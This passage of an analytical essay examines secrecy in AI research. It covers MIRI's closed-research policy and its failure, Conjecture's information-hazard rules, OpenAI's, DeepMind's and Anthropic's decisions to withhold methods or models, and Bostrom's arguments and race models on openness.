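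The other analogy was probability theory. It was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, even though it can't recognize a cat by itself and a programmer can build a cat classifier without thinking much about it. An alignment insight of this sort might help somebody build an unsafe AGI years later, in a way nobody had foreseen.

Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which sort of insight MIRI had found, so he concluded that MIRI should be slow, perhaps very slow, to release anything. He conceded that this worry matters less if AGI is close, since a new theory would then have little time to influence capabilities research. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how close AGI was, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if it came soon.

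This is the information-hazard half of premise 4, and whether it supports secrecy depends on how likely an insight is to be harmful and how the harm compares with the good. Suppose, for illustration, that publishing an insight of the interval-arithmetic sort does 10 units of good, and publishing one of the probability-theory sort does 30 units of harm. Publishing is then worthwhile if the chance of the harmful sort is below 25%. Two researchers who put the chance at 20% and 30% would adopt opposite policies while agreeing about nearly everything else. Soares gave no such estimates. He said he was describing his beliefs, not offering an argument that ought to persuade any rational person.

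The claim that outsiders could do little with MIRI's ideas is also in some tension with the claim that those ideas were dangerous. Soares could answer that the ideas were useless at the time but might become dangerous in five or ten years. That answer is consistent, but other alignment researchers could have spent those years turning the ideas into something useful.

Another reason was psychological. Soares reported that many MIRI researchers, himself included, flinched away from ideas whose potential for misuse they hadn't yet thought through. MIRI tried retreats and designated rooms where everyone understood that no idea would leave without a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process" and everyone's active support. Researchers said they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely there. The new policy let them share an idea with colleagues first and assess its dangers only when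 someone wanted to release it. Soares considered this an improvement even where the fears later looked "paranoid or silly".

The evidence for this is reports from people who had chosen to work this way, and people who feel freer may not have better ideas. The problem is probably real, though. When Bensinger (2018) shared the announcement in *On MIRI's new research directions* on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, the commenter Davidmanheim recognized the same problem in biosecurity, where specialists avoid discussing defenses in public in case they give an attacker ideas.

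Soares thought that isolation might also help people concentrate, as start-up founders say "stealth mode" does, but he didn't consider this a major reason for the policy. Another commenter, Ben Pace, thought this argument seemed "trivially correct". Pace quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck on three years of solitary work in the 1940s, and decided that MIRI's policy was quite sensible for doing research, though "a very bad strategy" for building a field.

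Of these reasons, only the fear of speeding up capabilities justifies keeping a finished, clearly explained result from people who want it. Researchers could get most of the other benefits by working in private with permission not to write papers. For example, MIRI could have let a team work unobserved for two years and then published everything.

Soares also argued for waiting on the grounds that MIRI could always publish later but could never take a publication back. It could also share a finding only with certain groups, such as those with a strong commitment to the common good. This relies on the responsible-actor premise, since MIRI would judge which groups qualified. Soares acknowledged that delay would give other people less time to build on a result, and that they might waste effort rediscovering it.

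### The costs MIRI expected

Soares acknowledged the policy's drawbacks, which he expected to be substantial. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, lose the chance to speed up other people's work, and get less scientific feedback from visitors and colleagues elsewhere. Donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved support, and keeping secrets would take effort and strain relationships. He hoped to recover some of the lost recruitment through workshops and wasn't very worried about slowing down outside researchers, but he thought MIRI would probably bear the other drawbacks "in full".

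These costs had kept MIRI from closing its research years earlier. By 2018 it had more money and less interest in outreach, and Soares predicted that the policy would bring a significant net speed-up.

Commenters on Bensinger's forum link raised further drawbacks. Donald Hobson pointed out that future MIRI researchers were probably still students, who prepared by reading what MIRI published. Hobson suggested posting rough notes online once MIRI was confident that they were safe. TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on closely related problems, said it would be frustrating to rediscover what MIRI already knew, but still thought the policy might be beneficial.

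John Maxwell mentioned a NASA practice in which three teams separately write the same software and the spacecraft uses the majority output, because the teams are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same place. On this view, having several alignment teams work separately could be an advantage, but the method only works if somebody eventually compares the results.

Soares treated the loss of feedback mainly as a loss of useful ideas. Feedback also helps a group discover its mistakes, which a group working in private has to find by itself. He worried that donors would give MIRI less money, but he did not discuss whether they had a claim to know what they were paying for.

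### Conjecture's rules for keeping secrets

MIRI published its reasons for secrecy but few of its procedures. Conjecture, an AI start-up whose staff did alignment research, published its procedures in its *Information Hazard Policy* (2022). The policy applied only to information that might speed up AGI, and it expressly excluded information that was merely bad for the company's reputation. That limit is valuable because an organization with general permission to hide dangerous information may start to hide embarrassing information too.

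The policy sorted projects into three levels:

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to move down a level |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals on a written list | Every project member and the coordinator agree |
| Private | Named groups, such as another alignment organization | Every project member agrees, and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Already fully open |

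Connor Leahy, the chief executive, was the coordinator and had access to every secret. Anyone could ask him to make a new project secret, and he was supposed to agree unless he could show a good reason not to. Staff who wanted to share a secret with another person first asked the project's leader and gave the rest of the team a chance to object. Leahy had the final say.

Conjecture justified dividing up its secrets with some arithmetic. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that 30 people all do so is 0.95 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 21%. Among five people it would be 77%. (This assumes that people leak independently of one another.)

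But the same arithmetic applies to releasing a secret. If each member of a project has a 90% chance of agreeing to release it, a team of five will agree unanimously about 59% of the time, and a team of ten only about 35% of the time. One reader of the version Conjecture posted on a forum found it odd that the more people knew a secret, the harder it would be to make it less secret. Another, from the organization Lightcone, warned that getting outsiders' approval could take months and suggested asking them to promise an answer within one month. This reader also thought that Leahy, as the only person who knew everything, would have nobody to discuss strategy with.

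Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky, Christiano and two other alignment researchers, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, as its trusted outsiders, though it hadn't yet confirmed anyone. They would have been a real check on careless publication. But Conjecture would consult them only after its own people had agreed to publish, so they could never tell it that it was keeping too much secret. They therefore couldn't make concealment safer as the reviewer in the earlier calculation did, by objecting to bad cases of it.

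Conjecture's policy was also more secretive than the one MIRI had published. Ideally, only people who needed to know would know how many secret projects existed. The company counted it as a leak if outsiders learned that it was interested in a published technique for training networks faster, since this would draw attention to the technique. It usually advised staff to talk about other work and avoid implying that they had anything to hide. If someone asked directly, though, staff were to admit that they were following a secrecy policy and explain why. This rule is meant to keep secrecy from becoming deception, but it protects only people who know to ask.

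Staff were to share information about secret and private projects by word of mouth where possible. This reduces leaks but leaves fewer records to examine if a decision goes wrong. Commenting on Conjecture's forum post, one reader asked for a report on how the policy was working after six months, and noted that the report might itself leak something.

### How MIRI's program ended

At the end of 2019, MIRI thought its new research was making "steady progress" but found the concrete results disappointing. It listed some public write-ups that year but said it did not mean to imply that they represented all of its research.

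A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He was unsure whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject, or flaws in the underlying theory. Progress had also been too slow, given how soon AGI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved on to different experiments. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) described the outcome more mildly, as less concrete progress than the staff had expected.

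Over the next two years MIRI's leaders spoke in public much more, though mainly about how bad they thought the situation was. Late in 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that it looked "incredibly grim". On April Fools' Day 2022 he published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity". Some readers weren't sure how seriously to take it. One of them, commenting later on the strategy in MIRI (2024), still thought the post had been needlessly confusing, but said this was different from dishonesty and that most people found MIRI candid.

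MIRI formally changed course in 2023. Its first priority was now an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people, its second was explaining the danger to a broad audience, and research came third. It described honest communication of this kind as a good default. It said it had made the change because its hopes for a technical solution had fallen and because the public and politicians had proved more receptive than it expected. At a forum in the US Senate, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had opened by asking the participants how likely they thought it was that AI would lead to doomsday. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gave the same reasons for the change. At the end of that year, MIRI (2024) reported that it had been hiring for its communications and policy teams.

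Between 2018 and 2023, MIRI changed its view of how to reduce the danger from AI, though its estimate of the stakes did not fall. In 2018 it had treated the prospect of catastrophe as a reason to publish less, and by 2023 it treated that prospect as a reason to speak out about the danger. The two positions are compatible, because a warning about AI does not explain how to build it. MIRI did not say that it regretted withholding its technical work.

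### What funders could see

Soares had expected closed research to make fundraising harder, but there is little sign that it did at first. In 2020, the year the program failed, MIRI received $4.38 million from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others. It spent slightly over $7.4 million that year. MIRI decided not to hold a formal fundraiser that winter, partly because support had already been so strong, and said it would make its case to donors when its plans were more solid.

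These grants indicate that some well-informed funders had confidence in MIRI, but the totals don't show how closely anyone had examined the private research. A funder can judge the researchers' earlier papers, their reputations and their general plan, and might also ask to see the secret work in confidence. If it doesn't, it is mostly betting on the people, which can be sensible, especially with a small group doing unusual research. But a failing project and a thriving one look much the same from outside until the researchers say which it is. MIRI did say, within about two years of announcing the policy, and deserves credit for doing so when donors were not pressing it for results.

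At the end of 2025, during MIRI's first fundraiser in six years, a prospective donor asked for a list of its outputs and its budget for recent years. The donor accepted that some projects might be too dangerous to describe, but suggested that MIRI could still disclose the hours spent on them, the general type of project, and whether they were still running. An employee replied that the old secrecy policy wasn't the reason for the missing lists. The employee said MIRI wanted the freedom to try many odd things, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one, and that donors who wanted to fund a specific, known product should give MIRI less.

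The employee, speaking personally, said that the research push had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing". It may well have been the right bet, but donors can't tell a good bet that failed from a bad one unless they can see what the researchers knew when they made it. The donor's proposal would have given them some information about this without revealing any dangerous idea, and the employee did not argue that it would be unsafe.

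### Jessica Taylor's objection

Jessica Taylor's *Occupational Infohazards* (2021) made a deeper complaint about MIRI, where she had been a researcher. Her account of its secrecy mostly concerns 2017, before it announced the policy. She wrote that MIRI asked a great deal of its employees and donors on the basis of extraordinary claims about its potential impact, but withheld the information they needed to assess those claims, saying it was dangerous. She added, "The information necessary to evaluate the justification for that suppression was itself suppressed."

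Suppose a colleague tells you that a file is too dangerous for you to read. If the evidence for this is in the file, you can't check it and can only decide whether to trust them. The colleague may be right, and may be sincere, but someone who was mistaken would tell you the same thing.

Taylor also wrote that MIRI encouraged her to think carefully about the harm that publishing might do, but not about its possible benefits or the harm of concealing things. She recalled a rule that researchers should not ask one another about their work, because some were on secret projects and would have to say so. Instead, they were to go to Soares, who would put people with similar projects in touch.

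Soares remembered this differently. He recalled that several researchers had wanted to do closed work and had argued at length over how much each project could keep private, including the names of the people on it. He said he had told them to come to him if they were having trouble, so that they could get back to research. Taylor answered that she specifically remembered hearing about a policy at a meeting. She said she had complained about it and thought MIRI might have changed it as a result.

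They also disagreed about a conversation on whether the ideas needed for AGI already existed. Taylor had understood Soares to mean that they probably did, and that he couldn't safely tell her more. He replied that he had never thought this likely, and she added a correction to her post. Soares had written in response to an earlier post of hers that he believed she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but that he felt misunderstood in places and that they had often miscommunicated. Another participant in the discussion thought any given paraphrase of Taylor's was more likely wrong than right, and suggested that she write "which I interpreted to mean" when reporting what people had told her.

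So her reports of particular conversations need some caution, but her main objection doesn't depend on them. MIRI's 2018 announcement partly answers that objection, since anyone can read it and judge whether the analogy with probability theory is a good one. However, nobody outside MIRI could check whether a particular unpublished result was dangerous. Her objection is therefore strong where the policy was justified by danger, but much weaker where it was justified by researchers' need to concentrate, because readers can judge whether researchers work better undisturbed without knowing any secret facts.

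Taylor pointed out that secret knowledge can sometimes be tested. Mathematicians in the 15th and 16th centuries kept their methods secret and proved they had them by winning contests. In one such contest in 1535, Niccolò Tartaglia solved thirty problems involving cubic equations without revealing his technique. Someone who secretly knew how to build a more powerful AI could give a similar demonstration, but every rival would then learn that a method existed, the kind of leak Conjecture's rules were meant to prevent. Having a trusted outsider read the work in confidence would avoid that problem.

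### Whether secrecy was to blame

MIRI's research failed after the institute stopped publishing by default, but this is weak evidence that secrecy did harm, because ambitious research usually fails anyway. Suppose a program like MIRI's would fail 90% of the time if secrecy made no difference, and 95% of the time if secrecy did harm. Someone who started out thinking these two possibilities equally likely should raise the chance that secrecy did harm from 50% to about 51% (0.95/1.85) after seeing the program fail.

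The new program also involved a different kind of research, and around the same time MIRI was hiring engineers to do work it had previously given to a rare type of mathematician. Even with complete records, it would be hard to separate the effects of these changes from those of secrecy.

The closest comparison is the work that MIRI continued to publish. In 2020 MIRI named two public projects as the most interesting: Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a new way to describe an agent and its surroundings, and Vanessa Kosoy's work on infra-Bayesianism, which deals with reasoners whose hypotheses do not include the true state of the world. Other researchers could read both and build on them. These projects did not solve the alignment problem either. But MIRI had chosen what to publish, so they might have differed from the private projects in many ways. MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about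 most of other groups' public alignment research.

Soares did not list secrecy among the possible causes of the failure, but he did list poor execution and a flawed theory, which outside critics can sometimes catch early. Secrecy may therefore have contributed by letting a mistake survive longer. It may also have sped up the research, so that the same program done openly would have taken, say, four years to fail instead of three. No public evidence supports the significant speed-up that Soares predicted, but nobody has shown that he was wrong.

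It is much clearer that the policy limited what other people could learn afterward. When a public project fails, researchers elsewhere can look for the error, salvage the good parts, or at least avoid repeating the attempt. MIRI's 2020 statement gave three possible explanations but no technical account that would let a reader choose between them. Soares and others still had some hope for the underlying theory then, but anyone outside MIRI who shared that hope would have had to start from the beginning.

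## How frontier labs came to withhold their methods

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, unlike MIRI, sell AI, and their competitors can use any method they publish. When these labs withhold something, they may be trying to prevent harm, protect their revenue or both, and an outsider often cannot tell which.

### The essay that Hassabis sent to Musk

On January 2, 2016, about three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, emailed Elon Musk about interviews in which Musk and Altman had praised open-sourcing AI (publishing it for anyone to use and modify). Hassabis thought open-sourcing was "actually very dangerous". He linked to an essay and asked for Musk's counterarguments. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from the court documents in Musk's lawsuit.

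In *Should AI Be Open?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) imagined scientists in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolize uranium, and with it the atomic bomb. To prevent this, they create a much worse danger: a bomb that anyone can build from car parts, but that blows up half the planet if the builder makes a small mistake. They send instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

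Alexander then described a race between two AI developers. Dr. Good will test her system for as long as safety requires, while Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins if neither has a head start. Dr. Good's best hope is that the most capable researchers join her and give her a lead. If she publishes her discoveries, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch on a dangerous system while she is still testing hers, so the most careless developer sets the pace for everybody.

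This argument assumes a hard takeoff. In Alexander's example, an AI is as smart as a cow on January 1 and far smarter than any human by February 1. The argument also assumes that powerful AI is hard to control, so nobody can safely skip testing and fix the faults later. Alexander agreed that if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control, openness would be useful because it would stop any single owner from using AI to gather too much power. But he thought even a monopoly would be far less bad than extinction.

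The essay is persuasive about what Dr. Good should do, but it tells the reader which developer is Dr. Good. Real developers have to work that out for themselves, and most of them will probably cast themselves in the part. If Dr. Amoral is ahead, secrecy protects his lead instead. (Whether secrecy makes a race safer overall also depends on how the racers respond to it.)

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, replied to Musk that if a hard takeoff happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He said sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and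 possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup", with Altman and Brockman copied in.

### A public promise and a private plan

A few weeks earlier, Altman had told the journalist Steven Levy that "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone". Alexander quoted the interview in his essay.

An organization can share everything now while intending to share less later, and an email between colleagues is not a formal decision. But Altman had already suggested requiring the board's consent to release dangerous technology, so he was considering exceptions when he made an unqualified promise.

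A researcher who joined OpenAI in 2016 because of that promise could reasonably have expected the openness to last. Sutskever described attracting such people as a reason to be open for the time being. If knowing the plan would have changed their minds, they had a good claim to be told. The emails show that some founders expected a change that the public promise gave no hint of, though they do not show that anyone set out to mislead recruits.

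The safety argument cannot justify concealing a plan to share less as AI becomes more powerful. Publishing a training method might help an unscrupulous developer build AI, but announcing the plan would not.

OpenAI later published almost that sentence. On an early version of its website, from when it had 60 staff, OpenAI wrote that it would not keep information private "for private benefit", but expected in the long term to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it still published most of its research but expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. Neither document gives competition as a reason for withholding research, and the earlier one seems to rule it out.

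In the Charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a "better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This promise is harder to keep if labs are secretive, because OpenAI would need to know how close the other project was.

In March 2024, OpenAI (2024) used Sutskever's email to argue that Musk had always understood that its mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI". The post's main text quotes the passage about not sharing the science and stops just before the remark about recruitment, but OpenAI attached the email itself.

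### GPT-2 and the nine-month experiment

OpenAI first acted on the Charter's warning in February 2019. It had trained GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, on text from 8 million web pages. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that OpenAI was releasing a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withholding the full model, the dataset and the training code. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk, such as fake news and spam, which are serious harms but well short of catastrophic.

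OpenAI admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right and called it an experiment. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but thought a delay would limit how many did so at first and give people time to discuss the risks. In May it released a medium-sized version, partly because many others could already train something similar, and shared larger ones with partners who were studying the dangers.

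OpenAI released the full model nine months after the announcement. It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and other developers had released larger models in the meantime. In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, people gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, so withholding only the largest version would have achieved little. There was some basis for the concern, though, because other partners, at the Middlebury Institute, had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

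OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model had already divided people. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended it, arguing that AI research could not progress sustainably unless developers considered how people might misuse their models. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but thought the company could have handled the release much better and warned that it was risky to hint at dangers without evidence.

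Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that the fear about GPT-2 had been "a misplaced worry", but he credited it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", releasing models in steps so that society can adapt to each one. If the nine-month delay was a mistake, it did fairly little direct harm. The greater harm may be that people who remember a false alarm are slower to believe later warnings.

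### GPT-4 and the competitive reason

By March 2023, OpenAI had a popular product, ChatGPT, and billions of dollars in investment, mostly from Microsoft. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains GPT-4's exam results and explains how the company predicted some of the model's performance from much smaller training runs. It omits the model's size, hardware, computing power and training method, and how OpenAI assembled the data. OpenAI attributed these omissions to "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It planned to give more technical details to third parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness, but did not say in that passage who they would be or when it would do so.

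The report gives both reasons without ranking them, but Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, put competition first in interviews. He said OpenAI was secretive primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment" (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*). He told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*). He repeated the point in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), adding that safety would become the main reason as models grew more capable.

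Sutskever's explanation is good evidence about OpenAI's motives in 2023, because he had a strong incentive to list safety as the first reason and didn't. It also means that OpenAI was by then doing what its early website had said it would not do. The company may have needed revenue to pursue its mission, in which case the benefit was not purely private, but a company could make the same argument for nearly any trade secret.

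When The Verge asked in 2023 why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, Sutskever answered, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He said that open-sourcing AGI made no sense if it was going to be extremely powerful. But he had already proposed the change in 2016, when he made much the same point to Musk. He may have meant that OpenAI had kept sharing for too long, or that some of his colleagues had once disagreed with him.

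In 2016 he was responding to a worry about how fast AI might improve, but at Stanford he argued from how much it could do. His example was an AI that could set up a biological research lab by itself, handling the paperwork, renting the space and hiring the technicians. He thought it would be obviously irresponsible to open-source something that capable, even though open-sourcing weaker models was "a great thing". This argument doesn't depend on a hard takeoff, which makes it easier to accept. It does require somebody to decide which models are too capable to open-source, and he acknowledged that people could disagree about that.

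### Would the lab withhold if it cost money?

When safety and profit both favor secrecy, an outsider can't infer the motive from the secrecy alone. Suppose that keeping a method private earns a lab an extra $10 million. A lab that cared nothing about safety would keep it private, and so would a lab that valued the added safety at $50 million. If keeping it private cost $10 million instead, only the lab that cared about safety would do it. One test of a lab's stated reason is whether it would still withhold the method at a loss.

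A lab can pass this test for the wrong reasons, such as accepting a loss now because it expects a reputation for caution to attract customers or placate regulators later. It can also fail the test and still do something useful, since hiding a dangerous method purely out of greed also keeps it from Dr. Amoral. It isn't always obvious which choice costs money. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* raises the possibility that OpenAI's move away from openness was bad for its business.

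The responsible-actor premise makes the two motives harder to separate, even for the lab itself. A lab that believes it is the safest can reason that revenue buys computing power, which keeps it in the lead, and that its lead protects everyone, so every commercial secret looks like a safety measure. Such a lab would find the test unusually hard to pass, because giving up money would seem to make the world more dangerous.

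By Sutskever's account, safety was not yet the main reason for the secrecy about GPT-4, so that secrecy fails the test. OpenAI also sold access to the model from the start. Kahn noted that people could use it to find ways of making improvised explosives or chemical weapons, and hiding the training method doesn't prevent that. The secrecy mainly hinders people who want to build a similar model. GPT-2 is harder to judge, because OpenAI was not selling it and so gave up little revenue by withholding it. The company released the full model once it saw little reason not to, which is consistent with its stated reason for withholding it.

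Six days before the GPT-4 announcement, Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it generally doesn't publish capabilities research because it does not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It gave no commercial reason. The researcher Andy Matuschak complained in his notes on the document that it did not discuss anyone's incentives, although Anthropic's founders, funders and staff would all face strong pressure to accelerate.

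A safety-minded lab would adopt this policy, but so would a lab that only wanted to protect its trade secrets. Two of Anthropic's other choices are better evidence of its motives. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, but used it for safety research instead of releasing it to the public. It started to deploy Claude only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic probably lost customers by waiting, and may have lost the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot.

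Anthropic has also published some alignment methods that it describes as economically valuable, such as Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a set of written principles. A company that cared only about its competitive position would have had reason to keep them private. Neither choice shows that Anthropic would pass the test today, when it has far more revenue to lose.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind researchers, that the lab had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy for publishing papers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to the reporting quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), DeepMind held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to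 convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing.

Google researchers introduced the transformer, a design for neural networks, in 2017. OpenAI built GPT-4 on it, then withheld the details of GPT-4 from everyone, including Google. A Google executive could reasonably conclude from this that a company that publishes its best ideas helps competitors who may not publish theirs. One researcher could not imagine DeepMind publishing "the transformer papers" now.

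According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's own models performed worse than others. It is hard to find a safety reason for that, since knowing that a model performs poorly doesn't help anyone build a dangerous one. Conjecture's secrecy policy expressly excluded merely embarrassing information like this.

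The researchers said that DeepMind had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. That could be good practice if the weaknesses were security flaws, because OpenAI would need time to fix them before attackers learned about them. Withholding this work also gives Google no obvious advantage. So DeepMind's restrictions may have had several motives, although the ones its researchers described were mostly commercial.

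### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and declined to make it generally available. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic considered the model "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in existing software. The company published a 244-page account of the model's abilities, its first for a model it was not selling to the general public.

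InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reports that access went to members of a consortium called Project Glasswing. Its 12 founding organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, were to use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers could exploit them. More than 40 other organizations also had access, but WaveSpeedAI, an AI vendor, noted that their names were not public. The public could therefore learn that the model existed and roughly what it could do, but could not get a full list of its users.

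OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 but withheld the method behind it. Anthropic later restricted access to Mythos Preview itself, which addressed the danger better because people could do harm just by using the model.

The restrictions loosened quickly. By early June, Anthropic was expanding the consortium to about 200 organizations in more than 15 countries, and 9to5Mac (2026) reported that new members had to meet its security requirements. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 had safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Vetted users got Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards removed. The next version came out in September, and its public and restricted products were the same model with different safeguards,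 according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*.

WaveSpeedAI reported that Anthropic had committed $100 million in usage credits to the program and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic also did not put its best model on general sale until about two months after announcing it, which was part of the delay that Amodei thinks lost the company much of its lead.

On the other hand, partners paid five times as much for Mythos as for Anthropic's model Opus 4.7, according to Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview*. The program also introduced Mythos to some of the world's largest companies. A wave of hacking with Mythos would have been terrible for Anthropic's business, so even a selfish company might have delayed a wider release.

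The restriction probably cost Anthropic money, at least in the short run, so it is better evidence of a real safety motive than the secrecy about GPT-4. An outside accountant with access to the sales forecasts could make a firmer estimate.

By late 2026 the leading labs also had stronger models that they had not released, and Anthropic and OpenAI were limiting who could see the weaknesses they had found in cryptography. Outsiders can apply the test of asking what a lab gives up by holding back a model only if they know the model exists.

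### The best case on each side

Defenders of closure can accept that the labs have mixed motives, because publishing a method that would help a reckless developer is dangerous whatever the lab's reasons for hiding it. A lab that waits until its models are obviously dangerous may already have published most of what a competitor needs. It may also need practice at withholding its work. OpenAI made this argument about GPT-2 in 2019, when it said that AI researchers would eventually have to develop norms for publication, as biologists and security specialists had been trying to do for years.

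Critics can accept that some methods are too dangerous to publish and still object that a lab which keeps everything private hides what other people need to protect themselves. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI told The Verge that people could not judge where GPT-4 would fail without knowing what data OpenAI had trained it on. He compared this to trusting a self-driving car without knowing whether it had ever driven in snow. William Falcon, who runs another AI company, asked how researchers were supposed to suggest fixes when a model went wrong. Sutskever agreed that it would be good for more people to study the models, and said OpenAI gave some research institutions access for that reason.

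Openness can also prevent a few companies from controlling a very powerful technology, as Sutskever acknowledged at Stanford. Secrecy gives those companies more power and lets them decide when the danger is great enough to justify withholding their methods. Jess Whittlestone, then head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons for withholding details of GPT-4. But she told The Verge that individual companies should not be making these decisions, and that independent third parties should do more to scrutinize the risks of releasing a model.

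The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because a confidential reviewer would address much of what concerns each. Unlike the public, the reviewer could also see whether the withheld information was dangerous or merely profitable.

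## Whether secrecy makes a race safer

According to premise 4, disclosure helps a less careful rival. But secrecy also changes how close labs believe their rivals are, which partly determines how careful they are, so it could make every competitor more cautious or more reckless. The formula *d* × (*q* − *p*) × *L* left out this effect because it treated each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe as fixed, so secrecy could only change who leads.

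### Bostrom's kinds of openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if AI developers shared more of their work. He thought almost any increase in openness would do good in the near future, because free code and published ideas spread useful techniques. In the long run, he thought the effects of openness about extremely advanced AI would depend on what developers shared.

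If everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the competitors, and the race gets closer. Suppose the leader's AI works, but making it safe would take another six months. The leader could take that time and stay in first place with a year's lead, but not with a month's. The same problem arises if the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

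On the other hand, openness lets outsiders help. Bostrom suggested that they might help safety research more than capabilities research, because developers can more easily fool themselves about whether an AI is safe than about whether it works. Secrecy keeps out critics who could catch that mistake.

| What the developer shares | Bostrom's long-run assessment |
|---|---|
| Scientific ideas and source code | Tightens the race and makes it harder to pause |
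| Safety techniques and risk analysis | Good, unless it gives away too much else |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed: society can prepare, but racing may get worse |
| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good, because it builds trust |

Premise 4 is strongest for the first row. A good reason to hide training code doesn't also justify hiding who controls the lab or what dangers it has found. The second row is less simple than it looks. MIRI kept its alignment research private because it could not tell which insights would also speed up capabilities.

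Bostrom also considered the plan Sutskever had sketched to Musk in 2016, to share early and stop sharing later. He saw some merit in it, because ideas published early would probably have spread by the final stage anyway. But if a developer can stop sharing whenever it likes, its rivals can't count on a share of the benefits, so they have as much reason to rush as before.

Bostrom's assessment also depends on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today might accept more risk to get the benefits of advanced AI sooner, while someone who gives future generations equal weight would care more about avoiding extinction. Bostrom based his conclusions on argument rather than data, and he called them tentative.

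### A race in which knowledge raises the risk

Bostrom had earlier helped to build a mathematical model of such a race. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

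A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where the teams don't mind who wins, to 1, where each thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team could gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose first that two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2 don't know anyone's capability, even their own. If one team cuts its safety level from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises by about 5 percentage points. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins now carry a 10% chance of disaster, which lowers its chance of a safe win by 5 points. The loss cancels the gain, so both teams choose complete safety and the risk is zero.

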